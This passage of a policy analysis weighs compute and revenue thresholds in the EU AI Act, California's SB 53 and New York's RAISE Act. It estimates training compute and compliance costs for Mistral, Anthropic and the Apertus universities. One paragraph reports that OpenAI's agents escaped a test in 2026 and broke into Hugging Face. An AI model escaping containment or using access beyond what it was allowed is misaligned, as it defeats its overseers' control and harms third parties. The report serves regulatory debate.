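| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
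| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Only Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection have far less money than the market leaders. Inflection is a doubtful case, since most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. The others are leading AI companies or belong to very large businesses, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The true number of developers is probably higher by now, because the list is more than a year old and covers only publicly disclosed models. Epoch AI also could not rule out 22 other models that it thought were below the line. But some listed models may not belong there. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Such errors matter most for the smaller developers, because their models are closest to the line.

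Being on the list also does not determine whether the EU's strictest duties apply. The AI Act covers only models on the EU market. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing one.

The laws mostly don't reach startups that adapt other companies' models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $28 million of computing at the price assumed earlier.

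### Non-profits and open-weight models

None of the 12 developers is a non-profit. The formula from the first section (six FLOP per parameter per token) shows how far below the compute threshold some well-known open models are. DeepSeek-V3 uses only part of its network for each token, so the calculation counts only the parameters in use.

| Model | Developer | Parameters in use × tokens | Training compute |
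|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit | 32 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All three are general-purpose models under the Act, which also covers models that developers give away. Below 10^25 FLOP, the developer of a free and open-source model doesn't have to write technical documentation or a guide for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Above that threshold, the exemption ends. The universities behind Apertus would therefore take on a full set of testing, security and reporting duties if they trained a successor with 60 percent more compute.

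### Developers above 10^26 FLOP

Much less is known about models above the states' threshold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 also exceeded the threshold, and Claude Opus 4 may have. CSIS counted three models above the threshold in May 2026.

That is far fewer than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Secrecy explains part of the gap. Another likely reason, which became clearer in December 2026, is that some of the best models need less compute than outsiders assumed.

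All the developers known or suspected to have crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold are among the richest in the industry. The three states' lighter duties for frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue therefore seem to apply to nobody yet, unless a smaller company has crossed the threshold without saying so.

### How the laws spare small companies

Most obligations in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* explains. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If a group with $3 billion in revenue then buys the startup, it will need one,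 because the group's revenue now counts. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company has some time to prepare.

The lighter duties should be cheap. If they took 200 hours a year at $300 an hour, they would cost $60,000. A company that passes $500 million in revenue takes on the $1.2 million a year in audit fees and regulators' charges estimated earlier, or about 0.24 percent of its revenue. That added expense is unwelcome, but too small to be a good reason for a company to keep its revenue below the threshold.

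The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended Act uses California's revenue test instead. This change helps companies that spend heavily but earn little. It also keeps companies with high revenue covered as computing gets cheaper, which the cost test would not have done.

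The EU has no revenue threshold that exempts developers from its duties on systemic-risk models. It instead offers much vaguer relief to small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in assets. A recital in the Act, an explanatory passage without the force of a rule, says these companies should have simplified ways to comply. The Code of Practice says they may be exempt from some reporting commitments and lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

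The hypothetical developer training a model with near 10^25 FLOP, with 200 employees and about €46 million in revenue, would qualify. Even if simpler reporting halved its document costs, it would still have to test and secure its model, which accounts for most of its compliance costs.

Small developers of general-purpose models don't get the Act's usual protection from large fines either. For most breaches, a small company's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. The separate article on general-purpose models has no such rule, so the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, €15 million is about a third of a year's revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a small developer may still spend more on lawyers because of the risk.

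The Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would extend several of the Act's concessions to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Most of these concessions, such as simpler technical documentation, concern high-risk systems, so they would do little for a company whose only product is a general-purpose model.

The federal proposals are more lenient toward smaller developers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, has a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company below that threshold would have no frontier duties, even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has proposed covering developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or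 spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The next table applies five of these tests to four invented companies, all of which sell in the EU.

| Test | Startup: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million revenue | Well-funded lab: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue, $1.5 billion research budget | Software company: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion AI revenue | Large developer in 2030: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $72 million, $5 billion AI revenue |
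|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | None | Light duties | None | All duties |
| Original RAISE Act | None | All duties | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties, some relief | Systemic-risk duties, perhaps some relief | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Anthropic's proposal | None | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53 with a 10^25 line | Light duties | Light duties | All duties | All duties |

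In California, the well-funded lab would have only light duties because it has not sold much yet, even though it can afford to train one of the world's largest models and do any amount of compliance work. This is the main weakness of a revenue test, and a spending test fixes it.

### Why cheaper models reach a fixed threshold

The computing cost of reaching a threshold is simple to calculate:

cost of reaching the threshold = threshold in FLOP × price per FLOP

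At $2.00 an hour for a chip running at 25 percent of its top speed, the assumptions used earlier, one FLOP costs about $2.25 × 10^-18. Reaching 10^25 FLOP then costs $22.5 million, and reaching 10^26 costs $225 million. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, the cost after *t* years is:

cost after *t* years = cost today ÷ 2^(*t* ÷ 2.1)

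The price of computing could fall faster. Epoch AI projects that the computing used in the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, while investment in them grows about threefold. Better hardware and longer training runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If that whole factor came from cheaper computing, the price would fall about 1.5-fold a year, which is the upper limit on those trends.

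| End of year | 10^25 FLOP, doubling every 2.1 years | 10^25 FLOP, faster case | 10^26 FLOP, doubling every 2.1 years | 10^26 FLOP, faster case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $22.5 million | $22.5 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| 2028 | $11.6 million | $9.6 million | $116 million | $96 million |
| 2030 | $6.0 million | $4.1 million | $60 million | $41 million |
| 2032 | $3.1 million | $1.7 million | $31 million | $17 million |

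As computing gets cheaper, a developer can cross the laws' thresholds without spending more on training. Training Apertus would cost about $14 million at today's assumed price. If prices fall at the slower of the two assumed rates, the same amount would buy 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, by the spring of 2028. A company that keeps spending $22.5 million on each model would go from the EU's threshold to the states' in about seven years at the slower rate, or five and a half at the faster one.

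If the smallest covered developer's compliance cost stayed at $1.9 million, it would equal almost a third of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by the end of 2030.

Keeping the thresholds fixed is a political choice. The Commission can change the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act, and the AI Act requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced that power with the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. As a result, changing California's threshold now takes a new law.

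### The dispute over the 10^25 line

Anthropic supported SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but in June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold. Its framework for US lawmakers (Anthropic, 2026) uses the two-part test in the table above, with the $500 million figure adjusted for inflation. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme scaled to the harm a theft could cause. These duties go well beyond SB 53, so it matters more which developers are covered.

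The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the test would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Nvidia has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and earns far more than $500 million from AI, so it also seems to qualify, unless lawmakers excluded revenue from chips.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices after policymakers asked what its ideas would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill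 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes that statement and attacks the draft as too weak.

David Sacks criticized the bill for covering too much. On 17 October he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, EconoTimes reported.

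Neither report mentions a revenue or spending test. If the bill contains the framework's test, as the spokesperson's statement implies, most of the objection fails. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $70 million development budget would be exempt however cheap computing became, because those limits would not fall with the price of chips. If the bill has only the FLOP threshold, Sacks is right that it would reach smaller developers over time, since a training run that costs $22.5 million today might cost $6 million in 2030.

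Even with the framework's test, the objection partly applies to established software companies. As they add AI to their products, more of their income may count as AI revenue, depending on how the law defines it. A company with $2 billion in AI revenue could become subject to every duty in the bill by training a mid-sized model for $12 million in 2028. It could easily afford to comply, but it would be far from the frontier.

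Four days after Sacks's second statement, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises his post. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure is therefore comparable with the states' threshold, which also counts reinforcement learning.

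This is strong evidence against treating 10^27 FLOP as the frontier. If a leading model can use less than 10^26, the proposed threshold is less than ten times below it, rather than 100 times. "Most" allows for exceptions, and another LessWrong user guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. McCandlish had no data on other companies, but he believed that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, so a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals, though Anthropic can afford to comply better than almost any other developer.

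The disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 is too high to catch every frontier model, but McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so it doesn't establish that 10^25 is the right replacement.

### Missing capable models or burdening small developers

A threshold can fail by leaving out a dangerous model or by imposing expensive duties on a harmless one. Heim and Koessler give cheaper computing and better training methods as opposing reasons for changing a threshold. Together, these trends make both failures more common, and moving the threshold to reduce one makes the other worse.

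Supporters of a lower compute threshold often cite an incident from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP alone. But SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm. If the break-in fell outside that definition, a lower compute threshold would not have made it reportable. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

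Pairing a low compute threshold with a revenue or spending test avoids most of the conflict. It would cover the Claude models that SB 53's compute threshold misses and exempt Z.ai, which spent $216 million on research computing in about a year. But it can't cover a capable model from a company with little money. DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading models when it came out in December 2024, and at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP it was below every threshold discussed here.

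Another option is to lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and keep its two tiers. Small developers above the threshold would then have to publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents, so regulators would at least know that their models existed. Only large developers would need safety frameworks and risk-assessment summaries. At the $60,000 assumed above, the lighter duties would cost the smallest hypothetical developer less than 0.1 percent of its $70 million development budget.

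Anthropic suggests in its framework that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. This would measure the danger more directly, but a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. The five-person testing effort assumed earlier costs $900,000, so a carelessly designed capability threshold could impose on exempt companies much of the cost they were supposed to avoid. Lawmakers could reduce that cost by allowing a cheaper first screen. One run of the seven agent benchmarks priced earlier costs at most $7,431, and only models with high scores would need the full tests.

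Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers using it to help leading companies coordinate the pace of development. Unlike a FLOP count, pretraining loss reflects better training methods as well as more computing. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which gives models many of the skills that regulators worry about, so two models with the same loss could pose quite different risks.

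## Does Mistral face a disproportionate burden?

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the only European company on Epoch AI's list of developers that have probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. It has far more money than a typical startup but far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. On the estimates below, complying with frontier AI rules costs Mistral only a few million dollars a year, but as a share of revenue or development spending, its cost is 20 to 60 times Anthropic's.

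### Money, staff and computing

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led the round, and existing investors including a16z, which fought SB 1047, took part. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) put the total raised by July at about €3.7 billion, so Mistral has raised roughly €6.7 billion in all.

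Mistral's revenue is less certain. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million. Sales have probably grown since, so using that figure may overstate the burden. Mistral's total headcount is also uncertain, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the science team alone has about 300 people. The calculation below assumes 1,000 employees.

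Mistral's largest model, Large 4, came out in October 2026. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen puts the number of chips at 4,000 and says training took roughly two months. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, including networking, 4,000 chips would cost about $200 million.

### Which rules apply to Mistral?

Mistral's launch announcement does not give Large 4's training compute, but the hardware allows an estimate. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the usual 16-bit format. If the chips averaged 35 percent of that for 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds, the total is:

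4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5.2 million = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic-risk models, but the total would fall below it if the chips averaged less than about 20 percent of their top speed. Estimating compute from training tokens also leaves room for doubt. Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so it would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 or Apertus used.

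The legal status of Mistral's earlier models is also unclear. The two on Epoch AI's list were on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act. Mistral classifies Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. That could be correct, since Large 3 would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, but Mistral's own classification isn't legally decisive.

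| Rule | Test | Mistral's position |
|---|---|---|
| EU, all general-purpose models | Puts a model on the EU market | Applies |
| EU, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 FLOP | Probably applies to Large 4 |
| EU relief for small and medium-sized firms | Fewer than 250 employees | Too large |
| Proposed EU relief for small mid-caps | Fewer than 750 employees, and turnover up to €150 million or assets up to €129 million | Too large |
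| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | Does not apply yet |

Mistral no longer counts as a small or medium-sized firm because its science team alone is over the staff limit. It is therefore too big for the EU's concessions, but it has only a small fraction of its main competitors' revenue.

The state laws could soon apply to Mistral. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, suggested to Franzen that larger models would follow. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11 months on the Large 4 cluster, or two months on 22,000 of the same chips. At the price per FLOP used earlier, it would cost $225 million, about 7 percent of the September funding round. After such a run, Mistral could be the first known developer in the states' lighter tier if its revenue in the previous year was $500 million or less. With higher revenue, it would also be subject to the Illinois audit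 and the two regulators' charges, estimated earlier at $1.2 million a year.

### From fighting model rules to signing the Code

In 2023 Mistral was among the best-known opponents of imposing duties on developers of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for these developers, but in November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Mensch argued on X that the Act should remain a product-safety law and regulate applications, whose makers would then demand safe models from their suppliers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules for models.

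Google and Microsoft took much the same position, which would have moved costs onto Mistral's customers. The final Act still imposed duties on model developers. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument for protecting a European champion had also benefited a large American company.

In July 2025, Mensch and more than 40 other European executives signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The request covered the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the EU later postponed only the high-risk rules. Mistral does not appear to have published a figure for its own compliance costs.

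Days after the letter, Mistral said it would sign the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral among 28 organisations that have signed all three chapters, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and much smaller developers such as Pleias. The Commission says signing reduces a developer's administrative burden compared with proving compliance some other way. Signing is consistent with the letter, since a company can want a law delayed and still choose the least burdensome way to comply with it.

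In October 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French radio that the company was only "a few months" from catching up with its American rivals, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). If so, more than a year of legal duties on its models has not kept Mistral far behind. But he has good reason to be optimistic in public, and FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) judged that Large 4's early results were not yet at the level of the best American systems.

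### What Mistral has published

The public summary of training data is the duty that outsiders can check most easily. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B, a small model, is five pages long and covers three versions of the model. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. Mistral lists types of site, such as academic repositories and patent portals, in the field for the most relevant websites, but doesn't name any sites. It entered "NA" in the field for the names of its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

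A document like this is cheap to produce. If it took 100 hours at $300 an hour, it would cost $30,000. A fuller answer might not take many more hours, but it would reveal more. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a line from Mistral's help pages before the duty applied: "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Stanford's reviewers gave the company no points on any question about the data, computing or hardware behind its Medium 3 model. The duty may harm Mistral more by giving information to competitors and copyright lawyers than through the cost of writing the document, and none of the compliance estimates count that harm.

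Mistral was slow to publish a summary, but so were other developers. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without a meaningful summary. By August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* had found summaries from many more developers, though the lab's researchers came across those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. The AI Office is now looking into compliance with the duty to publish summaries, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, so Mistral may yet have to spend more on compliance.

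Mistral has published some safety results too. It made Large 4 available through its own service on 6 October and planned to release the weights three weeks later. In between, it gave cybersecurity companies and public authorities a version with lighter moderation and had them try to misuse it. When it released the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests in the cyber-related parts of three public tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused 51 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K3 94 percent.

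Those results cover only part of what the Code expects. The Code also lists biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation among the risks to assess. Anyone who downloads open weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so a refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

The three-week wait probably cost Mistral little. A developer with $400 million in revenue loses about $2.3 million if a new model comes out three weeks late, under the earlier delay assumptions. But customers could already use Large 4 through Mistral's service, and the company spent the time on more reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on one coding benchmark from 28 to 41 percent.

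### The burden in numbers

The next table gives the inputs for Mistral and Anthropic. Only the revenue figures come from the companies, and both of those are annualised.

| Input | Mistral | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $400 million | $32.6 billion | Rate reported in February 2026; twice the first half of 2026 |
| Employees | 1,000 | 5,000 | Assumed |
| Development spending | $120 million | $7 billion | Estimated: three times the final training run |
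| Low compliance cost | $1.1 million | $1.5 million | The Future Society, for GPT-4 and for 10^26 FLOP |
| Middle compliance cost | $1.9 million | $5.0 million | Invented developers near 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP |
| High compliance cost | $7.3 million | $10.4 million | Middle estimate plus five security engineers and five full-time testers |

The estimate of Mistral's development spending is based on an assumed cost of $40 million for Large 4's final run, which would buy 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the price used earlier. The estimate for Anthropic is based on an assumed final run of 10^27 FLOP. That may be too large, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but it also spends heavily on research outside its final runs.

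| Cost estimate | Share of revenue (Mistral / Anthropic) | Share of development spending (Mistral / Anthropic) | Share of staff time (Mistral / Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% / 0.005% | 0.9% / 0.02% | 0.2% / 0.06% |
| **Middle** | **0.5% / 0.015%** | **1.6% / 0.07%** | **0.3% / 0.08%** |
| High | 1.8% / 0.03% | 6.1% / 0.15% | 1.3% / 0.3% |

The low figures for staff time count only testing. On the middle estimate, Mistral's burden is about 31 times Anthropic's as a share of revenue, 22 times as a share of development spending and 3.4 times as a share of staff time. The gap in staff time is much narrower because Anthropic earns far more per employee.

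Mistral's percentages would change with better data. If Blackwell chips rent for $4 an hour, the final training run cost about $23 million, and the middle estimate of compliance costs rises from 1.6 to 2.8 percent of development spending. If revenue has doubled since February, compliance costs 0.2 percent of revenue instead of 0.5. And if Large 4 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the law doesn't require most of the testing and outside evaluation, at least until 2027.

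Mistral also sells medium-sized and small language models and specialised ones for speech and documents, which adds to its compliance costs. If five more model families each needed 200 hours of documentation a year, the annual cost would rise by $300,000. The Act's exemption for free and open-source models might not cover Large 4, even if the model fell below the threshold, because Mistral planned to release the weights under its own licence, according to Franzen.

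Large 4's abilities could also make it expensive to test. Mistral says the model is among the five best in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity skills, and advertises that it performs tasks that closed models refuse, so testers can't stop early. Security may cost Mistral less, however, because it publishes its best model's weights and needs to guard them only until release. The five security engineers in the high estimate are therefore probably too many, though Mistral also has customers' data to protect.

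### Is it a handicap?

The strongest argument that Mistral faces a disproportionate burden concerns staff rather than money. Internal testing alone takes five people for four months, and some of them have to be researchers who could otherwise be improving the next model. That is only about 0.6 percent of the science team's working year, but few of the team's 300 members will know how to test for biological risks or loss of control. A company with a separate safety department loses much less research time when a regulator sends it questions. Anthropic would also do much of its testing without the rules, so the gap in incremental cost may be wider than the table shows.

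Mistral also can't avoid the EU's rules by releasing a model elsewhere first. An American developer could hold a model back from Europe for a few months and keep most of its revenue. Mistral sells itself as Europe's alternative to American developers, so delaying a European release would remove much of customers' reason to choose it.

Still, $1.9 million is about 0.06 percent of the September funding round. At $4 a chip-hour, it would pay for about five days' use of the cluster that trained Large 4. Even the high estimate is small compared with the gap between Mistral's computing budget and those of the leaders, which does far more to keep Mistral behind. Removing the whole cost would probably not change the company's position noticeably.

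Foreign developers that sell in the EU have the same duties as Mistral and must also appoint a representative there. The Act therefore gives American companies no legal advantage over Mistral in its home market. FrenchWeb names four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, as the main competition in open-weight models, and none is on the Commission's list of signatories. They must still comply, but European companies can download their models for free, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with little business in Europe. Mistral will have a fair complaint if the AI Office pursues it and leaves them alone, but it is too early to tell whether that will happen.

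Compliance may also help Mistral win customers. It supplies more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC, and promises them systems that are "fully controllable and auditable". A bank or ministry needs documents to show its own regulators, and a supplier that already has them is easier to approve. One additional contract that brought in $2 million a year after costs would cover the middle estimate of compliance costs. There is no evidence yet of how often compliance helps win contracts, and it would give Mistral little advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which have signed the same Code.

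On balance, Mistral carries a small but disproportionate burden compared with the largest developers. The burden could become heavy if regulators set a costly minimum standard for security or required far more detail about training data.

### A developer with far less money

The Swiss universities behind Apertus are a better example of a developer that the rules could hurt, because they have no revenue from selling models. But Apertus is below the EU's threshold, so it needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. If these took 200 hours, they would cost $60,000, or 0.4 percent of the $14 million estimated earlier for its training run.

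Small developers have managed this part of the law well. Early in 2026 only four developers had published a summary, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. Kieran Maynard, who tracks the filings on a personal website, later found the EU's standard form completed for Apertus and for Bielik, a Polish model, while Mistral, Anthropic and xAI had not yet filed one. A developer with no reason to conceal its data may find the form easier to complete than a richer company does.

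A successor to Apertus that passed 10^25 FLOP would take on the same $1.9 million in yearly costs as Mistral.

| | Mistral | Successor to Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $40 million | $22.5 million |
| Employees | 1,000 (assumed) | 50 (assumed) |
| Compliance cost, middle estimate | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Share of final run | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Share of staff time | 0.3% | 5.6% |

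Compliance's share of the training run understates the burden on a university group, which often gets free time on a public supercomputer but can't use it to pay testers. The share of staff time, 20 times Mistral's, is a better measure. Unless the group qualified for one of the exceptions described earlier, it would have to find a grant for the compliance work or stay just below the threshold.
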